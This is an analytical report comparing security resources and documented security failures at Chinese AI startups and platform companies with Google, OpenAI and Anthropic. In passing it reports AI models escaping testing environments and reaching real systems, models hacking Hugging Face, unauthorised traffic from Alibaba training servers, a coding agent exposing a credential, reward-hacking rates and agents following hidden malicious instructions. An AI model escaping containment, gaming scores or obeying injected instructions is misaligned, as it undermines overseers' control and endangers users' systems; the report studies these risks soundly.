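An updated version followed in July 2025. Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site, reprints it in Chinese and English. The English title now refers to "security and safety", while the Chinese title still has only *anquan*. The promises on teams, data and infrastructure stayed the same. Five more companies signed, none of them among the eight.

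### What the signatories have published since

The Seoul signatories agreed to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Sources conflict on whether Zhipu did. Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) appears to list Zhipu's framework as published and partly implemented. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, from October 2025, found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. The institute's later *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to June 2026, also says that Zhipu has no published framework. The index is probably more reliable, and the earlier entry may have relied on Zhipu's own description of its work.

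The index gave Zhipu 0.88 points out of 4.3, Alibaba Cloud 0.87 and DeepSeek 0.47. These scores mostly measure safety, so they can't be used to rank the companies' security. But the index credits Alibaba with a safety strategy that involves both the Qwen team and the group's security team. This is some of the better public evidence that Alibaba's security staff work on Qwen, even if part of that work is about what the model says.

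Follow-up on the Chinese commitments has been limited. The alliance's website summarises 43 common practices for meeting them, but Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) found these generic and uninformative about individual companies. MiniMax promised to appoint a leader for safety and security, but none of its senior managers has this as their main job.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in September 2026 and a new safety department at ByteDance in October. A company that delays releasing a model's weights has to guard them for longer. According to the newsletter, China's new export controls on AI probably won't end the publication of weights. If those controls cover unpublished weights, companies would have a legal reason to know exactly who can copy them.

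### A minimum or a burden

No published figure shows what any of the eight companies spends on compliance, but MiniMax's accounts allow a rough estimate. If MLPS filings, audits and incident reporting required three full-time people at its average cost per employee, MiniMax would pay about US$600,000 a year, or 0.7% of its 2025 staff costs. Three people would be a negligible share of Alibaba's staff costs, but Alibaba has many more systems to grade and test, so its total compliance costs must be much higher.

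Fixed costs therefore weigh more on the startups, but they are too small to explain a large gap in security. They would seriously strain a company of 30 people, and none of these four startups is still that small. The demand on staff time is a greater burden. If one member of a four-person security team spends the year preparing documents for testers, the team loses a quarter of its capacity for other work.

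The rules force a startup to do some things it might otherwise postpone, such as keeping logs and putting one person in charge of security. Pressure from customers may be stronger than pressure from the law, as it probably was with Zhipu's certificates, but a company that earns most of its revenue from a consumer app faces less of it. Overall, the rules probably narrow the gap between startups and big companies a little for public services and personal data. They do much less for training clusters and unreleased weights, where companies of both kinds can decide how much protection is enough.

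## Security failures on record and what they show about resources

In January 2025, DeepSeek left a database open on the internet, and anyone who found it could read users' chats in a web browser. The cloud security company Wiz discovered it and published its findings on 29 January, nine days after DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model that made it famous. This is still the best documented security failure at any of the eight companies.

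### The DeepSeek database

Wiz started by listing DeepSeek's addresses on the public internet. It found about 30, most of them harmless, such as the chatbot's page and the documentation. Websites normally accept connections through two standard ports, which are numbered channels into a computer. The researchers also tried other ports and found two unusual ones open. These led to a ClickHouse database, a type companies often use to store and search logs. It required no password, and one of its pages let the researchers type commands in a browser.

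Wiz's researchers asked the database for a list of its tables. One held more than a million log entries, the earliest from 6 January, with chats, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal services in plain text. Wiz concluded that an outsider could fully control the database and, depending on its settings, might also have been able to read passwords and files on the server. The researchers didn't test this because they limited themselves to listing what was there. They had found the database "within minutes" of starting, according to Fortune (2025).

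DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it, within an hour according to BeyondMachines' *Researchers discover DeepSeek servers exposed unprotected leaking sensitive records*. It is unknown whether anyone else had got in first. Judging by the oldest log entry, the exposure could have lasted about three weeks. It could also have been shorter, if DeepSeek opened the ports only days before Wiz looked, or longer, if DeepSeek had deleted older logs.

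The database had neither a login nor a network rule keeping it off the public internet, and either would have stopped Wiz. DeepSeek had also written keys and chats into its logs in readable form, which made the mistake much more serious. Preventing this doesn't take a large department. An engineer can add a network rule in a few minutes, and a program can check 30 addresses for open ports every night. The case therefore suggests that nobody at DeepSeek had the job of checking, more than that DeepSeek couldn't afford security. A cloud provider wouldn't normally have checked either, since under shared responsibility the customer secures its own databases.

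Wiz reported no theft of model weights. The logs came from DeepSeek's public services, so they are weak evidence about its training cluster, which may have been on a separate network. Wiz sells tools for finding this kind of mistake, so it had a reason to dramatize the discovery, but DeepSeek's quick repair suggests that the basic facts are right.

Reuters (2025) reported on 27 January that a cyberattack had also hit DeepSeek as users flocked to it, and SecurityWeek adds that the company limited new registrations because of the attack. Limiting registrations is a reasonable way for a small company to keep a service running. It is hard to tell how much of DeepSeek's trouble came from attackers and how much from its sudden popularity.

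### Moonshot and Zhipu

In April 2026 a person using Moonshot's Kimi for a routine task received a stranger's résumé, including the name, phone number and work history. *Kimi AI Model Leaks User Resume Data, Causing Privacy Breach in China* (2026), a machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, reports that the information was genuine and that legal action was under way. The entry suggests that Kimi failed to keep users' sessions apart. Kimi may instead have reproduced the résumé from its training data. That would be a mistake in choosing data, which a security engineer watching the servers would have had little chance of catching.

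Two other problems at these companies are known only from public catalogues of software flaws. Vulners' *Moonshot AI Kimi AI 安全漏洞* (2026) lists a flaw in Kimi's preview function, recorded in June 2026, that let scripts hidden in a page run. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-48141* (2024), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in Zhipu's coding assistant CodeGeeX. A specially written message could make the assistant give an attacker everything the user typed before and after it. INCIBE rates the flaw's severity 7.5 out of 10. Neither entry is evidence that an attacker used the flaw.

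Chinese regulators have also criticised both companies. According to the South Korean broadcaster KBS, a national cybersecurity centre announced in May 2025 that Zhipu's Qingyan app had collected more information than users had agreed to, and that Kimi had accessed data unrelated to its functions. Inspectors had checked apps on the Yingyongbao store between 16 April and 15 May and cited 35 of them, according to OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025). KBS puts the total over three rounds of checks at 132 apps. Even a company with excellent defences can commit privacy violations like these, because it chooses what its own app collects.

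The most serious accusation against Moonshot came in September 2026 from Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. It alleged that on ten days between May and July, Moonshot secretly passed nearly 300,000 Kimi requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. According to unwire.hk's *中國 AI 被指一度由 Claude 代答 解放軍重要地點閉路電視 一度流入美國系統* (2026), Moonshot used 5,380 fake accounts to do this, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek of forwarding requests too. 聯合新聞網's *偷用美AI翻車！解放軍用大陸模型抓異常 敏感資訊竟被Claude看光* reports that one user, an engineer at a large Chinese state company, had entered several firms' internal code and working login credentials.

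Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek had not replied to press inquiries made outside office hours. China's commerce ministry had recently rejected American claims of large-scale distillation as having no basis in fact or law, according to HK01's *中美AI競賽｜月之暗面被控「出貓」 用Claude答覆回應Kimi用戶*. This general denial didn't address the forwarded requests. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, and outsiders can't check Anthropic's records. If its account is right, Moonshot sent the data away itself rather than losing it through a failure of its defences, so extra security staff would have helped only if they had the authority to object.

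### MiniMax and the planted links

An outside researcher can usually examine only the parts of a company that face the internet. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a way to learn about the rest. Between July and November 2026, HD Moore, chief research officer at the American industrial security company Dragos, and his team sent nearly two million requests to AI services. Each contained a web link or login details that nobody had a legitimate reason to use. Any person or program that used either must have seen the request.

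According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, the team put each secret into only one request to one provider, so it knew which route had leaked. It also sent identical requests to the same model through several resellers. A leak that appeared with only one reseller probably came from that reseller, while one that appeared with every reseller that forwarded requests to the developer probably came from the developer.

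From July to October, unidentified parties opened links contained in more than half of the requests sent to one Chinese laboratory's models, and in about two thirds of the requests marked as not to be stored. Moore later identified the laboratory as MiniMax, according to The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*, a Reuters story. The links were typically opened two to three days after the request, from an internet connection in Singapore, and only when the request reached MiniMax's own cloud, not when other companies ran its models themselves.

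MiniMax replied that its security system had collected links from messages arriving through other providers and opened some of them to check for threats. It said it hadn't kept full conversations, had deleted the links and had stopped the practice. In the requests it examined, it had found no evidence that anyone outside had seen customers' conversations. Atlas Cloud, an American reseller, said this explanation was consistent with its own findings.

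The explanation is plausible, since security tools do open links to test them. A delay of two or three days is odd for a tool meant to catch threats, though the links may have waited in a queue. In its statement, MiniMax didn't address two other findings that Moore reported. One planted link appeared weeks later in a chat on Feishu, ByteDance's workplace messaging platform, and devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. Researchers also saw attempts to download private code collections mentioned in MiniMax requests. A security analyst could have pasted the link into the chat to ask colleagues about it, but then people in mainland China would have seen part of a request. That would worry resellers such as Atlas Cloud, which had chosen MiniMax's data centres in Singapore to keep its customers' data from being processed in China.

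Even by MiniMax's own account, a security tool stored data that customers had been promised would not be stored. Perhaps nobody had checked what the tool collected against the terms on which resellers sold the service. That check takes one person a few days, and a small company can easily fail to assign it to anyone.

OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models, emailed users to warn that third parties might have read what they sent to MiniMax. It withdrew MiniMax's no-storage label and advised users to replace their keys, according to *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026). OpenRouter also removed three hosting companies and took the label off 125 connections, some only as a precaution, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026).

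A leak involving a Chinese model isn't always its developer's fault, because the Chinese startups publish models that anyone can host. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names those hosting companies as Together AI, Phala and Novita. At Together AI, an AI coding agent exposed a credential, and an outsider used it to download stored requests to models from MiniMax, Zhipu and Moonshot. At Phala, an attacker broke into a server running a DeepSeek model. Novita wrongly sent some MiniMax requests to MiniMax itself from 28 May to 11 November, according to IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商*.

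### The documented cases

The table includes the cases above and the two described earlier, at ByteDance and Alibaba. "Disputed" means that the company denies the claim or gives a different explanation, or that a rival made the claim and the company hasn't confirmed it.

| Company | Date | Cause | Duration | Company's response | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | January 2025 | Database open to the internet without a password | Unknown, logs from 6 January | Closed promptly after notice | Wiz |
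| DeepSeek | January 2025 | Attack on its online service | Unknown | Limited new registrations | SecurityWeek |
| DeepSeek (disputed) | Alleged September 2026 | Users' requests forwarded to Claude | Unknown | No reply when asked | unwire.hk |
| Moonshot | April 2026 | One user's résumé shown to another, cause unconfirmed | Unknown | None reported | OECD |
| Moonshot | June 2026 | Flaw in Kimi's preview function | Unknown | None reported | Vulners |
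| Moonshot (disputed) | May to July 2026 | Users' requests forwarded to Claude | 10 days | Declined to comment | unwire.hk |
| Zhipu | October 2024 | Flaw in CodeGeeX exposing chats | Unknown | None reported | INCIBE |
| Zhipu, Moonshot | May 2025 | Apps collected or accessed too much data | Unknown | None reported | KBS |
| MiniMax (disputed) | July to October 2026 | Links in users' requests stored and opened | At least three months | Described a security check, said it had stopped | The Standard |
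| ByteDance (disputed) | June to July 2024 | Intern's alleged tampering with model training | Up to two months | Dismissed and sued him | TechNode |
| Alibaba | Published 2025 | Unauthorised traffic from training servers | Unknown | Cloud firewall raised the alert | *Let It Flow* |

The table covers AI products and AI teams, so it leaves out the shops, payment systems, messaging apps and general cloud services where most of a platform company's failures would probably occur. Tencent and Baidu don't appear, but they may still have had failures. None of the cases involves the reported theft of an unreleased model.

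### Why counting failures misleads

Nine of the eleven rows concern startups, but this doesn't establish that startups are less secure, because the count depends on what researchers chose to examine. Wiz examined DeepSeek because R1 had suddenly made it popular, according to TechTarget's *Wiz reveals DeepSeek database exposed API keys, chat history*. The open database of an equally careless but unknown company would probably have gone unreported. Dragos tested AI services that customers reach through outside providers, which is how MiniMax sells part of its output. That test would not have detected a failure inside the cluster where Tencent trains Hy.

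Company size biases the count in the opposite direction. DeepSeek had about 30 addresses facing the internet. Suppose a platform company has 1,000 such addresses, and researchers find one open database at DeepSeek and three at the platform company. The platform company would have three times as many failures, but DeepSeek's failure rate per address would be about 11 times as high. Nobody outside the companies has the figures needed to make this adjustment.

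Companies with more security staff also detect more of their own failures. The ByteDance case became public only after the company had identified a suspect. If a similar intern had damaged training runs at a startup with four security staff, the researchers might have blamed bad luck and continued. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of the three hosting companies knew about the intruders until Dragos told them, and that one break-in dated from mid-July. Without Dragos's test, none of these break-ins would have been on record.

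Many failures also never become public. The authorities don't have to publish the incident reports they receive, and private companies have no stock-market investors to inform.

Incident databases are an incomplete record of security failures. In July 2026 the AI Incident Database's *MiniMax* page listed only Anthropic's accusation that three Chinese startups had used fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. That accusation concerns MiniMax's conduct towards a rival, and the page did not mention that links in MiniMax customers' requests were being opened that same month. *The Escalating AI Security Threat in the Cloud* (2026), by the security vendor NSFOCUS, analyses 48 incidents from 2025, 21 of them related to AI, and ranks misconfigured cloud systems first among the causes. DeepSeek's database fits that description, but NSFOCUS chose the cases, so they can't show how common each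 cause is.

Even a complete record of failures would be hard to interpret with only eight companies, four startups and four platform companies. If each company is counted only as having had a public failure or not, Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives the probability that chance alone would divide the failures between the two groups at least as unevenly as observed. If four companies had failures, there are 70 possible sets of four, and only two of them fall entirely within one group. The two-sided probability of such a split is therefore 2/70, or 0.029, which is below the usual 5% threshold.

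Any weaker result in the same direction misses the threshold. The probability would be 8/56, or 0.143, if all four startups and one platform company had failures, or if three startups and no platform company did.

The actual cases don't come close. All four startups appear in the table, along with ByteDance and Alibaba, which gives a probability of 0.43. Leaving Alibaba out, on the grounds that its firewall worked, gives 0.143. A stricter count that starts in 2025 and excludes privacy violations removes ByteDance and Zhipu. Without Alibaba, that count has three startups and no platform company, and the probability is again 0.143.

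The test would probably miss even a large real difference. If every startup had an 80% chance of a public failure and every platform company a 20% chance, the complete split would occur only about one time in six (0.8^8). The test also doesn't control for fame, size or secrecy, so a significant result could arise just because researchers had looked harder at startups.

### Comparing the failures themselves

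The details of each failure are more useful than the number, particularly which control failed, how long the problem lasted and who noticed it.

The startups' clearest failures involved basic controls on public services and users' data, such as a missing password or a security tool that didn't comply with a promise about storage. The ByteDance case involved an insider with a valid account. This difference is roughly what one would expect if platform companies had dealt with the basics but still struggled with insiders, though a handful of cases is weak evidence. Basic mistakes at a platform company would probably involve an old shopping or advertising system, so they wouldn't be in the table. The missing controls were also inexpensive. DeepSeek and MiniMax probably lacked, if anything, a person responsible for checking, which a startup could fix with one or two good hires.

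Repair times don't show much of a gap. DeepSeek only had to close off a database, which it reportedly did in one hour. Tencent allows two hours for a critical vulnerability, but its rule also covers flaws that need new code. A small company may even have an advantage, because the engineer who reads the warning can often make the change without asking another department.

More staff should make the biggest difference in detection, and the cases fit that expectation. Outsiders discovered the problems at DeepSeek and MiniMax, while ByteDance identified its own suspect and an Alibaba firewall alerted the ROME team. MiniMax's links were opened for more than three months, until the activity appeared to stop on 22 October, four weeks before Dragos published. MiniMax may have noticed the problem itself, or somebody may have told it. The comparison is also biased, because a startup that catches an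 intruder early and fixes the hole has little reason to tell anyone.

Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu run security response centres where outside researchers can report flaws. Moonshot's handling of one outside report suggests a weaker process. The testing company Mindgard told Moonshot in July 2026 about a way around Kimi's safeguards, but Moonshot asked for more information only after the BBC approached it, the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports. The flaw concerned what the model would discuss, which is a safety problem rather than a security one, but a report about an open database might have waited just as long.

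A reporting channel is also one of the cheapest items on the list. It needs a published address, someone to read the messages every day and a rule about how soon to reply. Even with cash rewards, it would probably cost less than one more engineer's salary.

Tests that treat every company the same may give more comparable evidence. Dragos's method avoids part of the problem with fame because small and large providers get the same kind of planted links. OpenRouter is adapting the method to check providers itself. If those checks included models run by Alibaba or Tencent as well as MiniMax, the companies' leak rates could be compared request by request. An outsider can't test training clusters this way, because planting a false secret there requires access to the cluster.

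## Comparison with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google, which develops the Gemini models through Google DeepMind, had been defending a search engine, an email service and a cloud business for many years before it released a chatbot. OpenAI and Anthropic started as small laboratories that hired their own security staff and rented most of their computing from larger technology companies. Google is therefore comparable to Alibaba or Tencent, and OpenAI and Anthropic to MiniMax or Zhipu, though OpenAI and Anthropic are now far larger than any Chinese AI startup.

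### What the American companies disclose

The American figures are only a little better than the Chinese ones. In August 2021 Google promised to spend $10 billion on cybersecurity over five years. The plan included work on open-source software that the whole industry uses. Google didn't say how much would go to protecting its own systems, let alone Gemini. Its AI researchers presumably use the company's login and monitoring systems, as the Qwen team presumably does at Alibaba.

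Google's protection has also failed against an insider. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. According to prosecutors, he spent about a year, starting in 2022, pasting the contents of files into a notes application on his work laptop and uploading the results to a personal account.

Anthropic has disclosed more about its security staffing. In the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what its models can do, it estimated that its stricter standard for protecting model weights would require roughly 5–10% of employees to work on security or closely related tasks. In August 2026, it said about 150 engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy work.

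That number leaves out the people who already worked on security and includes reliability engineers, whose main job is to keep the service running, so it is not a count of Anthropic's security staff. MiniMax had only 415 employees in total at the end of 2025, so a transfer of that size would take 36% of its workforce, compared with probably about 3% at Anthropic. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives revenue of $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and $6.6 million per employee over twelve months, which implies a workforce of at least 5,000.

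Anthropic also postponed the start of training on a new base model by more than a month to strengthen its defences against theft of weights, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The company disclosed this in October 2026 in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement could lead to lawsuits, so the delay is probably real. It suggests that someone at Anthropic can put security ahead of a training schedule, and that the company had judged its existing defences inadequate for the new model despite its ample funding.

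In the same filing, Anthropic reported that four models had escaped their testing environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. A mistake in tests run with an outside partner had left the environment connected to the internet. OpenAI paused some training in 2026 after its models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Isolating a test environment is ordinary security work, but both companies, which are among the best-funded AI laboratories in the world, got it wrong. Alibaba's ROME team had a milder problem of this kind, which a cloud firewall caught.

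The filing also lists many threats, including state-backed hackers, employees pressured to share secrets and applicants using false identities, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. MiniMax's annual report does not include theft or intrusion among its principal risks. This is partly because American prospectuses list almost everything that could go wrong, while annual reports in Hong Kong are shorter.

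### How the two fields differ

Anthropic and MiniMax are the easiest pair to compare, because both have published figures for investors.

| | Anthropic | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | At least 5,000 (estimated from revenue per employee) | 415, December 2025 |
| Revenue | US$33 billion, January to September 2026 | US$79.0 million, 2025 |
| Cash and similar assets | About US$131 billion, October 2026 | Just over US$1 billion, end of 2025 |
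| Known suppliers of computing that also develop models | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, SpaceX | Alibaba |
| Signed the Seoul commitments | Yes | Yes |
| Weights of main models | Secret | Often published |

Anthropic's cash figure comes from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the prospectus. MiniMax's figures are almost a year older and predate its listing, so the table overstates the difference somewhat, but not enough to matter.

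The relevant comparison for the resourcing gap is between each company and the big groups in its own country. Alphabet, Google's parent, has about 190,000 employees, up to 38 times as many as Anthropic, while Alibaba has more than 300 times as many as MiniMax. These ratios differ much more between the two countries for revenue. Alphabet took in just over $400 billion in 2025, about nine times Anthropic's annualized revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Alibaba's annual revenue is about 1,800 times MiniMax's, at roughly seven yuan to the dollar.

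Anthropic and MiniMax both rent computing from competitors. Anthropic agreed in April 2026 to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, and has a separate deal worth up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI business, which develops the Grok models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, Anthropic will pay it about $3.1 billion a month. MiniMax's cap on purchases from Alibaba Cloud for all of 2028 equals about five days of those payments.

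A customer of Anthropic's size can probably negotiate its own security terms, such as separate buildings or a say in who may enter them, while MiniMax buys at Alibaba Cloud's standard rates. Anthropic can also move work between suppliers more easily, but it has to manage permissions, alerts and contracts at several companies. Each connection also gives attackers another possible way in.

Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". Alibaba's shares in MiniMax carry votes, and an Alibaba executive sits on MiniMax's board. A partner with only non-voting shares therefore has less formal influence over Anthropic than Alibaba has over MiniMax, though suppliers can also gain influence through contracts.

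The two countries also differ in who has promised to protect weights. Google, a platform company, and the independents OpenAI and Anthropic all signed the Seoul commitments and published safety frameworks. Of the eight Chinese companies, only the startups Zhipu and MiniMax signed. California's SB 53 has since added a legal requirement that large developers publish how they secure unreleased weights. Chinese law has no equivalent that mentions weights.

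American companies can also weaken their commitments. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger limits. Those pledges concerned safety more than security, but the companies put both kinds of pledge in the same frameworks, which they can rewrite.

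The clearest difference is openness. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) describes Chinese developers releasing a run of new models around the 2026 Spring Festival, including Zhipu's GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model that anyone can download. Google and OpenAI have published the weights of some smaller models, but they keep the weights of their best models secret, as Anthropic does, so a thief would have to break in to get them.

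### What outside ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the best-known rating that covers both Chinese and American companies. Its latest AI Safety Index, from July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts read the evidence and assign grades, and the institute averages these into a score out of 4.3.

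None of the Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators measures how well a company protects its own systems. The institute says it can't assess spending on protecting model weights because companies rarely disclose it. It looks instead at how companies assess the cyber risks their models pose to others. Its indicator on bug bounties covers rewards for finding safety problems in a model's behaviour, not security flaws in a company's network. The closest match is probably an indicator on how companies treat risk, which includes "containment". For that indicator, the institute grades published safety frameworks, and it found none from Zhipu, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

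| Company | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Current harms, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | C |
| Zhipu | 1.12 | 0.88 | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | C- | D- |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | D- | F |

The December scores come from the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's index. Google ranks third among the American companies, behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and Alibaba is almost level with Zhipu. If the index reflected security resources, Google and Alibaba would each lead their country's companies. DeepSeek was slightly ahead of Alibaba in December and far behind it seven months later. No publicly known change in either company's defences was large enough to explain the swing.

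The scores depend a good deal on disclosure. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the grades rest largely on public policies, research, news reporting and what the companies reveal. Answering the institute's survey is one of the 37 indicators, and Zhipu answered it while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. The institute also has to assume that official statements are true. Chinese companies do best on current harms, the area that relies most on tests of the models, where Zhipu and Alibaba are only one step below OpenAI and Google. The gap is wider on safety frameworks, where a company that publishes nothing can hardly score well whatever it does in private.

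Some of the gap is more than a matter of paperwork, though. A published framework gives outsiders something to hold a company to, and Zhipu could have published one with little effort. The institute's reviewers also had a guide to Chinese regulation, so that they wouldn't mark companies down for working under different rules. They concluded that the grades of Zhipu and Alibaba were due more to those rules than to the companies' own leadership on safety.

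The institute's comments on individual companies are more useful here than the scores. It credits Zhipu with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure" and with measures against threats from the models Zhipu uses internally. These comments offer a little outside support for the security arrangements Zhipu described to investors, though the institute may have relied on Zhipu's own survey answers.

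Remler's report, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, covers seven of the eight companies, all but ByteDance. It examines the capabilities, design and vulnerabilities of their AI systems to assess how those systems threaten the United States. The vulnerabilities it describes are therefore weaknesses in models, and they don't show how hard it would be to break into Tencent or Moonshot. One of its findings is that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as American ones.

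Remler also notes that better security can't protect Chinese companies from legal demands by their own government. Chinese law obliges companies to assist state intelligence work, and rules for generative AI give the authorities access to training data and model parameters. Remler, who advocates a tougher American policy, argues that no Chinese company has the legal or political room to refuse. These duties make it harder for any Chinese company to promise that nobody else can see its weights. They apply to Alibaba and DeepSeek alike, so they don't affect the gap between the big technology companies and the startups.

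Gray Swan, an American startup that tests AI models, runs a tracker with 17 benchmarks of how models behave as agents. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that models from Zhipu and Moonshot were among the worst at "reward hacking", or cheating to get a good score. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8% of cases, so a rich parent company does not guarantee a well-behaved model. In tests with hidden malicious instructions, attackers compromised Google's best model within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for the worst model, an open one from the chipmaker Nvidia.

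These results could affect a company's own security if its staff use its models as agents, as MiniMax's staff do. Neither Remler's finding nor the tracker shows that this has happened at a Chinese startup.

### A gap of the same size

The gap in security resources between China's platform companies and its startups may be about as large as the gap between Google and the American independents. The organisation is similar, and so are some of the weaknesses. The Google engineer and the ByteDance intern both had legitimate access, and neither company's large security department stopped them early.

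The security gap between large American companies and startups isn't known, though this view assumes it is. Google almost certainly has more security staff than Anthropic, but no published figure shows that it protects Gemini's weights better than Anthropic protects Claude's. Anthropic's month-long delay might even suggest the opposite, since a lab inside a large company may find it harder to stop a project that the whole company is waiting for.

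Comparisons based on the share of staff in security also have to assume that a small team works about as well as a large one. If Anthropic still had 5–10% of its staff in security or related work, that would be at least 250 to 500 people. The same share at MiniMax would be 21 to 42. With that many people, Anthropic could have specialists in insider threats, chips and data centres. MiniMax would need several of its people just for a round-the-clock watch, so it would still be further behind with an equal share.

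### A wider gap

The figures on size support the view that the gap between big companies and startups is wider in China. Chinese startups are smaller than the American independents, both in absolute terms and relative to the big companies they compete against. A few departures or one long illness could leave a team at MiniMax short-handed, but the same loss would barely affect Anthropic.

The argument from money is weaker, because MiniMax and Zhipu could each afford a security team of 40 or so. Anthropic also made security promises when its revenue was low. According to Mint, it earned only $41 million in 2023, about half of what MiniMax earned in 2025, and it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy that year. But Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, and may have cared more about security than the founders of an ordinary startup.

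Wealth may still matter for the largest costs. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that computing and infrastructure took 55% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 201% a year earlier. MiniMax's purchases from Alibaba Cloud alone equalled 96% of its revenue in 2025. Leaving a cluster idle for a month while engineers improved its defences would be very expensive for a company in that position.

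Anthropic needs more protection than MiniMax does, so having more staff doesn't necessarily make it better protected, contrary to the wider-gap view. More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 of revenue in a year, and it has to keep its most valuable weights secret. If the work has grown as fast as the team, its security engineers may be just as stretched. AI tools also complicate the comparison. Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Security engineers with those tools can probably check more code, but they also have far more to check.

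### A narrower or less important gap

The third view is that the gap in China is narrower, or matters less, because startups rent from the platform companies and publish many of their models' weights. Renting brings MiniMax some of Alibaba's protection, but Anthropic also rents, from Amazon and Google's parent. Renting therefore narrows the American gap too, probably by more, given Anthropic's bargaining power. It is a reason to think the gap in China is smaller than the headcounts suggest, but not that it is smaller than the American one. The benefit will also shrink if DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax move more of their work to their own data centres.

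Chinese companies publish the weights of more of their models than US companies do, which lowers the value of what China's AI startups could lose to theft. Anthropic has to guard a model's weights for as long as it sells access to the model, and perhaps longer. When MiniMax plans to publish a model, it has to guard the weights only until the release date, so a thief who copies them a week earlier gains only a week's lead. Open release doesn't give the startups more security. It also isn't unique to them, since Alibaba publishes many Qwen models and benefits in the same way.

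Keeping a model's weights secret also protects it less, compared with publishing them, than it seems to. A copy of the weights is worth far more than a collection of the model's answers, but competitors may still be able to learn a lot by paying for answers. Anthropic estimated that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, and Mint thinks these probably include laboratories training their own models on Claude's answers. On revenue of $33 billion over nine months, those customers would have paid between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion.

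People who think the gap matters less must assume that the startups will keep publishing their best models, which Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3 makes a little less certain. They must also ignore everything else a startup holds, such as the user chats in DeepSeek's exposed database, which publishing R1's weights did nothing to protect.
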